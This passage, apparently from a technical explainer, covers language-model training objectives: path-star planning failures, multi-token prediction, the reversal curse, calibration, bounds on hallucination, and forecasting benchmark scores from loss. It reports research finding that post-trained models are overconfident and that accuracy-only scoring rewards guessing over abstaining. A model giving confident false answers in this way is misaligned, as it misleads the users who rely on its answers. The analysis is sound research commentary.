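Arvid Frydenlund reproduced the failure and looked for its cause in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024). None of 11 runs learned the original task for any number of arms from two to five. When the prompt put the question first and listed each arm's edges in order, every run succeeded. But as Frydenlund later pointed out, when the arms are ordered, a model can find the answer by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, so this success is weak evidence that the models had learned to search.

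The 2025 follow-up is more convincing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new graphs throughout training so that the model could not memorise them. Ordinary training still failed on graphs with only nine nodes, but several changes made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes in the training context
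- using a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

According to Frydenlund, all of these changes succeed because they add easier versions of the problem. If the goal is only two steps from the start, a single step back from the goal finds the right first node, and the model can build on that to trace longer arms. Varying the goal or the length works even though the lookup shortcut remains available, so preventing the shortcut isn't necessary.

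This refutes the claim that teacher forcing cannot learn the task, but not the weaker claim that it learns the task inefficiently. Every change worked less well with more arms or longer ones, and the experiments did not go beyond five arms of 15 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also acknowledged that special workarounds might exist. They conjectured that stories with planned plot twists would cause the same failure, but did not test this. Frydenlund objects to extending the result that far, and I find the objection persuasive because the original task removes the easier cases that a varied corpus would probably contain.

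Changing the order of the answer can help on other tasks too. When two numbers are added, the leading digit of the sum may depend on carries from all the other digits, while the units digit depends only on the two units digits. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small model on three-digit sums, it learned fastest with the units digit first, more slowly with teacherless training and slowest in the usual format. But no single reordering suits all text. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2024 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which reversing natural language made perplexity worse. A more flexible remedy is to have the model write intermediate steps before its answer, such as the path back from the goal.

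### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the usual order but asks for more at each position. In the version by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, a shared network feeds n output layers, one for each of the next n tokens. The loss adds up their errors:

Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ ln qᵢ(token t+i | tokens up to t), with i running from 1 to n.

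In the example graph, the layers have to predict 8, 1 and 4 when the answer so far is only "5". The model can't look up 1 from 8, because 8 isn't in the answer yet. But 1 is a single step back from the goal, so the model can learn that step and then work further back. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this backward procedure on a star graph. It also reports that multi-token prediction does better than next-token training on arithmetic puzzles and logical satisfiability problems.

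On code, Gloeckle and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 12% more problems on the HumanEval benchmark and 17% more on MBPP than a comparable next-token model, but multi-token prediction made the smallest models worse. The advantage also shrank with more training. With 7 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, four-token prediction raised the share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%. With a trillion tokens, it raised that share from 40.7% to 43.1% and did not improve first-attempt results on HumanEval. Multi-token prediction did not improve results on multiple-choice tests either. On school mathematics, two-token prediction was ahead of next-token prediction after 200 billion tokens but behind after 500 billion.

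The extra layers can also speed up generation by proposing tokens for the main layer to check, which made Gloeckle and colleagues' models up to three times faster. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) improves this technique while leaving the main layer's performance about the same. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra multi-token objectives made next-token prediction significantly worse in its tests. A developer who compared models only by next-token loss could therefore reject one that plans better.

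The path-star task has a convenient order, but some tasks have none. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four open-ended tasks and scored the share of outputs that were valid, new and not repeats of one another. One task resembles wordplay, in which the writer thinks of the punchline first but puts it last. The model has to name two children of the same parent node and then the parent. With ordinary training, it learns to identify the parent from the two children, so it never needs to choose a parent in advance. Instead, it has to learn pair by pair which children share a parent. With 100 parents and 50 children each, it has to learn about 250,000 pairs instead of 5,000 parent–child links.

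The other three tasks involve triangles, circles and lines in graphs, and no order of the tokens makes them easy. Adding a teacherless loss raised the score of a model with 2 billion parameters on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the wordplay and triangle tasks. Small transformers gained little or nothing. On these tasks, next-token training needed more data but did not fail completely, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In a more realistic test on news summaries, diversity improved only slightly.

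### Facts learned in one order

Token order affects what a model can recall as well as what it can plan. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third set gave facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

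When the training text put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model gave the right name 0.0% of the time, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the data. Larger models, more facts and different training settings did not help, but models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

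Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent's name, it named the celebrity child in only 33%, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold personal information. Base models from Meta's Llama family showed the same asymmetry.

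Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe this as part of a more general problem. The chain rule works in any order, so for two tokens

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂).

A network trained only on the left-hand side may give accurate predictions for it and poor ones for the right-hand side. The paper calls this the factorization curse. As an alternative, it describes hiding a random share of each text, from none to all of it, and training the model to fill in the gaps. The model then learns to predict tokens from many parts of the text. The table gives accuracy in the trained order and then in the reverse order.

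| Test | Left to right | Random masking |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial key–value pairs | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Invented biographies: name and birth date | 100% / 0% | 100% / 68% |
| Questions on Wikipedia passages | 14% / 4.3% | 11% / 7.9% |

Random masking solved the artificial task but only partly solved the realistic one, where it also lowered accuracy in the trained order. Predicting any part of a text from any other is much harder than predicting the next token, and learning the reverse direction took many more passes over the data. On a star-graph task with two arms, models trained with random masking scored 100%, compared with 50% for models trained left to right.

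Adding a copy of each text with its tokens reversed did not help with the key–value pairs, because it also reverses the tokens within each name. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep chosen phrases, such as names, intact when they reverse a text. They report far better results on reversal tasks than standard training achieves with the same compute.

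A good test also has to check that the model isn't simply swapping names, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on reversed facts without marking them as reversed, it drew this kind of false conclusion 44% of the time. The errors disappeared when they marked the reversed facts.

### What the optimum permits and what gradient descent finds

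In the path-star task, each prompt has one correct answer, so the best possible next-token predictor gives the correct first node a probability of 1. Maximising likelihood on the full distribution therefore requires solving the task. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, not to a limit on what the network can represent. Most of Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fit their training graphs perfectly and so came close to the maximum likelihood on the training set, but they did this by memorising first nodes instead of learning to trace arms. In Frydenlund's 2024 study, many runs also overfitted a fixed set of graphs. In the 2025 follow-up, the training graphs were always new, so a model that only guessed the arm could not reach the minimum loss.

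The reversal curse is different because the training likelihood may not require reversal. If a fact appears in the training data only with the name before the description, no term in the loss measures how well the model predicts the name from the description. Two models can therefore have the same training loss even if only one answers the reversed question, as with the impossible prompts that Reizinger and colleagues studied. In the full distribution of human text, a true statement in one order makes the reversed statement more likely to occur too, so a model that fit this distribution perfectly would learn both. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of training tokens do not achieve this in practice, because so many facts are rare.

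Different data can lead gradient descent to a better solution under the same objective. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion parameters on facts in one order, and it answered almost no reversed questions correctly. A modified training set raised its success rate to 50%. Even with this improvement, the model may not store each fact as a single, reversible record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that models trained with masking store the two directions as separate entries.

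The reversal curse still appears in 2026 experiments, and path-star failures still appear in work from late 2025, such as *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Both results come from models trained or fine-tuned on narrow tasks, so they do not show how often the largest current models fail in these ways. An assistant can also avoid both problems by looking up a fact and placing it in its context, or by working backwards in writing before it answers. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts and expects it to recall them unaided. The developer can test for this by asking the model about each fact in both directions. Held-out text that states the facts in the training order would give a low loss whether or not the model can recall them in reverse.

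## Calibration and false statements

A model that has not learned a fact still assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and next-token training favours probabilities that match how often each answer occurs. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for other probabilities. Low loss and calibration are closely connected, but a calibrated model can still produce false statements, and for some kinds of fact this is unavoidable.

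### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

As with the biased coin, the expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If an answer is right with probability 0.6, the expected loss is 0.023 nats higher for a forecast of 0.7 than for a forecast of 0.6, and 1.18 nats higher for a forecast of 0.99. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability minimises its expected value. Squared error is also proper, but accuracy is not, because forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 both lead to picking the same answer and so get the same accuracy.

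If a model's forecasts of 0.7 come true only 60% of the time, replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the average log loss on those forecasts by 0.023 nats. The correction needs no new information about individual questions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a general result for yes-or-no outcomes and strictly proper losses, meaning losses whose expected value only the true probability minimises. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its forecasts lowers the expected loss. A calibrated predictor can still be of little use, like a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

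Real networks are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version that allows only gentle corrections. These act on the logit, ln(q/(1 − q)). A correction may shift each logit by at most 4, and the shifts at two logits may differ by no more than the logits themselves do. If G is the largest reduction in expected log loss from any such correction, then

2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S.

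S is a calibration error, defined as the largest absolute value of the average of (outcome − forecast) × weight, over all weights between −1 and 1 that vary slowly with the logit. If no gentle correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, S is at most 0.01.

Minimising the loss within a restricted family of models does not ensure calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, where x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the negative class and from −1 to 3 in the positive class. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve to these three steps, so it predicts well over 1/2 just below x = 1. The fitted model is miscalibrated even though it has the lowest log loss in its family.

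A deep network can represent a gentle correction to its predictions with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a network to be calibrated once training can no longer easily reduce the loss, though this is a heuristic about gradient descent, not a theorem. The argument also requires that reductions in training loss carry over to new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly and were poorly calibrated on new images, whereas a language model trained for one pass over a huge corpus has nearly the same loss on training text and new text.

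### From tokens to answers

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token such as A or B, so calibration on tokens is also calibration on answers. This doesn't necessarily hold for open-ended questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Kalai and Vempala (2023) also point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that tables that predict each word from the previous two are calibrated on tokens but mostly generate gibberish.

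Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration on answers directly. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, using string matching for some mathematics answers and another language model for the rest. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. For a calibrated model, the largest group should be correct on about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

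Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this kind of calibration holds exactly when no correction that raises or lowers the probability of the whole largest group, depending only on its confidence, can reduce the loss. But a language model has to make any such correction one token at a time, starting with the first. They therefore conjecture that training finds the correction only if the network can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, though it does not need to predict which answer is correct.

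Base models should therefore be calibrated on short answers but may not be when they reason step by step, because the final answer is then hard to predict from the question. More than 650 evaluations, covering models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, broadly supported this prediction. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

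Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's answer distribution from the question. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, parts of which remain unproved.

The average loss cannot replace such a measurement because, as with the court verdict, one answer hardly affects it. In a 1,000-token document, correcting the confidence in one answer from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by only about 0.00002 nats per token.

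### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots accuracy against the model's confidence in each of the options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, and the post-trained model's points lie much further from it.

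This result concerns one model and one-token answers, but later measurements suggest that the training objective affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises next-token loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with preference optimisation. In their other tests, post-trained models were typically overconfident, though some were underconfident on school mathematics.

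Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, but its confidence in that answer is 100%. Training that maximises the average score favours always giving the likelier answer.

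Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Newer models have since surpassed these four, but the result shows that models released well after GPT-4 were still overconfident. The test measured when models chose to answer, not the token probabilities shown in GPT-4's plots.

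### Why calibration allows false statements

Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text, including its errors. If 60% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same mistake, a calibrated model assigns that mistake a 60% probability in the same context. This would explain some false statements, but Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated model would produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every training document were true.

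They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each contains at most one such fact. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some true facts are missing from the training data. A classic estimate by Alan Turing, published by I. J. Good in 1953, puts the chance that the next document states a new fact at roughly the share of training documents whose fact occurs only once.
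2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, at least about that much probability.
3. The training data do not show which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. Almost all of this probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n,

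where n is the number of documents and M is the share whose fact occurs once. For example, let n be a million, M be 20%, and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. The hallucination rate is then at least 19.3% minus the miscalibration.

The bound uses the facts that occur once only to estimate how many facts are missing. A model may reproduce every fact that occurs once correctly and still hallucinate at this rate. The bound also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that documents repeat often.

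### Generating statements and classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by using the language model as a classifier. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn evenly from a set of E plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

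error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in classification) − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. If the classifier instead rejects valid statements that are common in the training distribution, calibration requires the model to put a similar total probability on rejected statements. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors.

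For example, suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 combinations of person and date. Of these statements, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365,000, which is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on half of the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the share of the model's statements that are false.

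Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason it favours honest forecasts. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a suitable common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the loss.

For arbitrary facts with prompts, the preprint gives a bound in terms of the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose prompt occurs exactly once with an answer. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates per person, and the bound with N training examples is

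error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 20% and N = 100 million, this comes to 18.0% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues give a round figure of at least 20%. The earlier bound would be useless here because 300/364 is more than 20%. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly s, so the bound is nearly as high as possible.

The singleton rate is a share of records rather than of people. If Einstein's birthday appears in eight of ten records and two other people have one record each, the rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question occurs in the training data, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

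Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model, so its answers illustrate hallucination but do not test the theorem.

Some errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. References to books and articles usually appear on several web pages, so the singleton bound gives little reason to expect models to invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that networks may be worse than databases at storing references.

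### What the bounds assume

The most important assumption is that the model answers about as often as the training text does. Kalai and Vempala's version has no prompts and no option to abstain. The later versions count "I don't know" as valid and allow it in the training data, but calibration still limits how often the model can abstain. If 90% of the relevant training examples give a date, a model that always abstains has δ = 0.9, so the bound doesn't constrain its error rate.

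When the text gives a date, a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 nats. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. Next-token training therefore favours guessing wherever text normally gives an answer, even if the model has no information about that answer.

The bounds for arbitrary facts also assume that the training data has no errors and the facts follow no pattern. The singleton-rate bound assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, whereas Kalai and Vempala allow many. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the training data, or several ways of writing a fact, would tend to make hallucinations more common. But a pattern would help the model predict facts, such as the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day.

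OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects some commentators' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The preprint describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes an intermediate position. The dispute is partly about wording. A softmax gives every string some probability, so a model that samples from it will occasionally produce a falsehood, but users care about how often this happens.

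The bound in OpenAI's theorem holds for any model's probabilities, however the model was trained, and the classification test is a device for the proof. The bound therefore holds even if, as russabbott objects in the Substack post *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's account confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. The pretraining loss does not mark any statement as false, and OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that russabbott quotes, that valid statements are harder to tell from invalid ones when no examples are labeled "invalid".

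Evidence from real models is more limited than the theory. Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration. Measuring the singleton rate of a web-scale corpus would require matching every paraphrase of every fact.

### Common misconceptions

Documents can also repeat the same falsehood many times, and fitting them better may then make a model less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant who could search the internet.

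Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model generated an answer predicting seven years of bad luck, while the smallest generated only "You smash a mirror." The scoring counted both this answer and "No comment" as true, so uninformative answers raised the small models' scores.

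The selection of questions may also have contributed, because Lin and colleagues removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right and used that experience to write more. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, so selection does not explain all of it. Awkward wording does not fully explain it either, because larger models did better on ordinary trivia with the same sentence structure.

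A benchmark made up of questions that a model tends to get wrong can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model has 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 700, a test made up of the other 300 would show 0% accuracy at 70% confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA from their prediction because its questions are not typical of the training text.

The trend with size has been a poor predictor of later results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the GPT-4 base model did slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that new training objectives would help more than size alone. But OpenAI did not check the feedback data for TruthfulQA questions, which have been public since 2021, so high scores are now weak evidence of truthfulness. A base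 model can still repeat a misconception when the context makes it the likely continuation.

### A check with abstention allowed

A developer can test calibration with a reliability curve, which plots accuracy against confidence:

1. Collect questions typical of the intended use, including some with no available answer. Do not select them by whether the model gets them wrong.
2. Sample about 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning, with "I don't know" as a separate group.
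3. If "I don't know" is the largest group, record an abstention. Otherwise, record the share of the largest group as the confidence, and check whether its answer is correct.
4. Sort the answered questions by confidence and plot the accuracy in each band, along with the share of abstentions.

With 100 questions in a band, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal may be sampling error. Lowering the temperature also affects the results, usually by raising the share of the largest group. Developers should therefore use the product's settings to measure the product's calibration and temperature 1 to measure the base model's.

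The curve does not show whether the model abstains at the right times. To test this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 questions. Model 1 answers all of them and gets 600 right, while Model 2 answers 700 and gets 525 right.

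| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model 1, average score | Model 2, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.05 |

Model 1 is more accurate, but Model 2 scores higher when each error subtracts a point. If neither model changed its behaviour at a threshold of 0.9, both would score lower than a model that abstained on every question.

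The 2026 SimpleQA experiment shows the same reversal in real models. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated threshold, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. Stating the threshold of 0.5 in the prompt, without the second answer, raised the score to 0.18. A developer who repeats the test at several thresholds can see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises, and whether its remaining answers are right often enough to justify the risk.

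## Forecasting task scores from pretraining loss

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to forecast the model's task scores from smaller runs. They usually start from pretraining loss because it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, whereas many task scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise.

### The two-step forecast

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

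L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

They then convert the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve of the form

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

They fit the remaining letters, which are constants, separately for each task. L is the task loss, the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct answer given the question. It excludes all text that has no bearing on the task.

For four-option questions, suppose b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8, and a new model lowers task loss by 0.018 bits per byte (0.05 nats per token at four bytes per token). Accuracy rises by 2.7 points if the old loss was 0.8, but by only 0.2 points if it was 1.3. The steep part of the curve also magnifies errors in the forecast loss. If the forecast is 0.8 and is off by 5%, the predicted accuracy is off by about 6 points.

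To fit the constants, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on eight multiple-choice tests.

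| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

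On the top four tasks, the forecasts were within about 2 points. On the other four, they were off by 6.9 points on average. For the two ARC science tests, both steps made the forecasts too low. The predicted loss was too high, and the curve gave too low an accuracy even for the actual loss. Bhagia and colleagues had also left out two tasks on which the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily, so a success rate of half somewhat overstates how well the method works. The two target models' scores on the top four tasks also differed by about 2 points, so forecasts this accurate can tell a developer roughly what a model will score, but not reliably which of two similar models will score higher.

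### Forecasts that leave out the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy Q directly from training compute C. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they use

−ln Q = A/C^α,

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. If ten times more compute halves the right-hand side, a Q of 0.50 becomes 0.71, and another tenfold increase makes it 0.84.

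In their comparison, the direct formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% for a two-step forecast with an S-shaped curve. They blame the second step for amplifying errors from the first. That may not be the whole explanation, because on average the two-step curves also fit the smaller models slightly less well. In another of their tables, which covers all 12 benchmarks, the direct formula's error averages 4.7% and is 13.4% on one programming test.

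These errors aren't comparable with those of Bhagia and colleagues, whose 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues forecast runs with at most 6.7 times the compute of the ones they fitted. A formula based on compute also doesn't account for improvements that lower the loss without using more compute, such as a better optimiser.

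In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask how high post-trained models, the kind most people use, score for a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fit a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then check it against models from a later period. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. A curve set far too high would also pass this check, since the share cannot exceed 100%, but a second measure that penalises loose curves was stable too. On competition mathematics, later models kept exceeding the curve.

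Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the curve on a knowledge test but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. An accurate forecast of a base model's score is therefore a less reliable guide to the finished assistant's score on mathematics and instruction following than on the knowledge test.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A model can assign more probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and still switch from the correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose the probability of the correct option doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, which lowers the loss on it by 0.69 nats. If the probability of the leading wrong option rises from 0.008 to 0.03 at the same time, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Both probabilities can rise because most of the probability was on text outside the options.

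Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to these wrong options. For each question in ARC-Challenge, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for the listed options, the share fell to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. A smoother score, the squared error of the probabilities, did not restore the correlation, so right-or-wrong scoring is not the only cause.

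Averaging over thousands of questions cancels some of this noise, which helps explain why forecasts for a whole benchmark can succeed. Averaging doesn't help when larger models assign more probability to the same wrong options, as they do on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

The format of the questions matters as well. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared three formats for MMLU:

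| Format | Share of variance in loss that compute explains | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List the options, score only the letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| No list, score the text of each answer | 68% | 57.7% |
| List the options, score letter and text | 61% | 81.3% |

With the last format, a two-step fit also worked for models from other developers (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3). This result is encouraging, but it covers only one benchmark.

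Smooth trends are less common across a wider range of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along the expected straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend. The 39% is the success rate of the simplest method, and other methods might work on more tasks. For example, an S-shaped curve might fit some of the sudden jumps.

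They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, whose setup differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

### How far the pretraining data sets the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the relation between general loss and task loss. The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, which looks back at every earlier token, while Mamba keeps a running summary of the text. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is filtered for educational content. The last three columns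 give the loss on correct answers.

| Model | Pretraining data | Average validation loss | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss over five validation sets, yet their losses on MMLU differ by 3.09 nats. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. Switching the architecture changes the MMLU loss by only 0.1 to 0.3 nats. Tokeniser, model size, context length and optimiser settings also had little effect in the full set of experiments. One group of published models departed from the curve, possibly because they use the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

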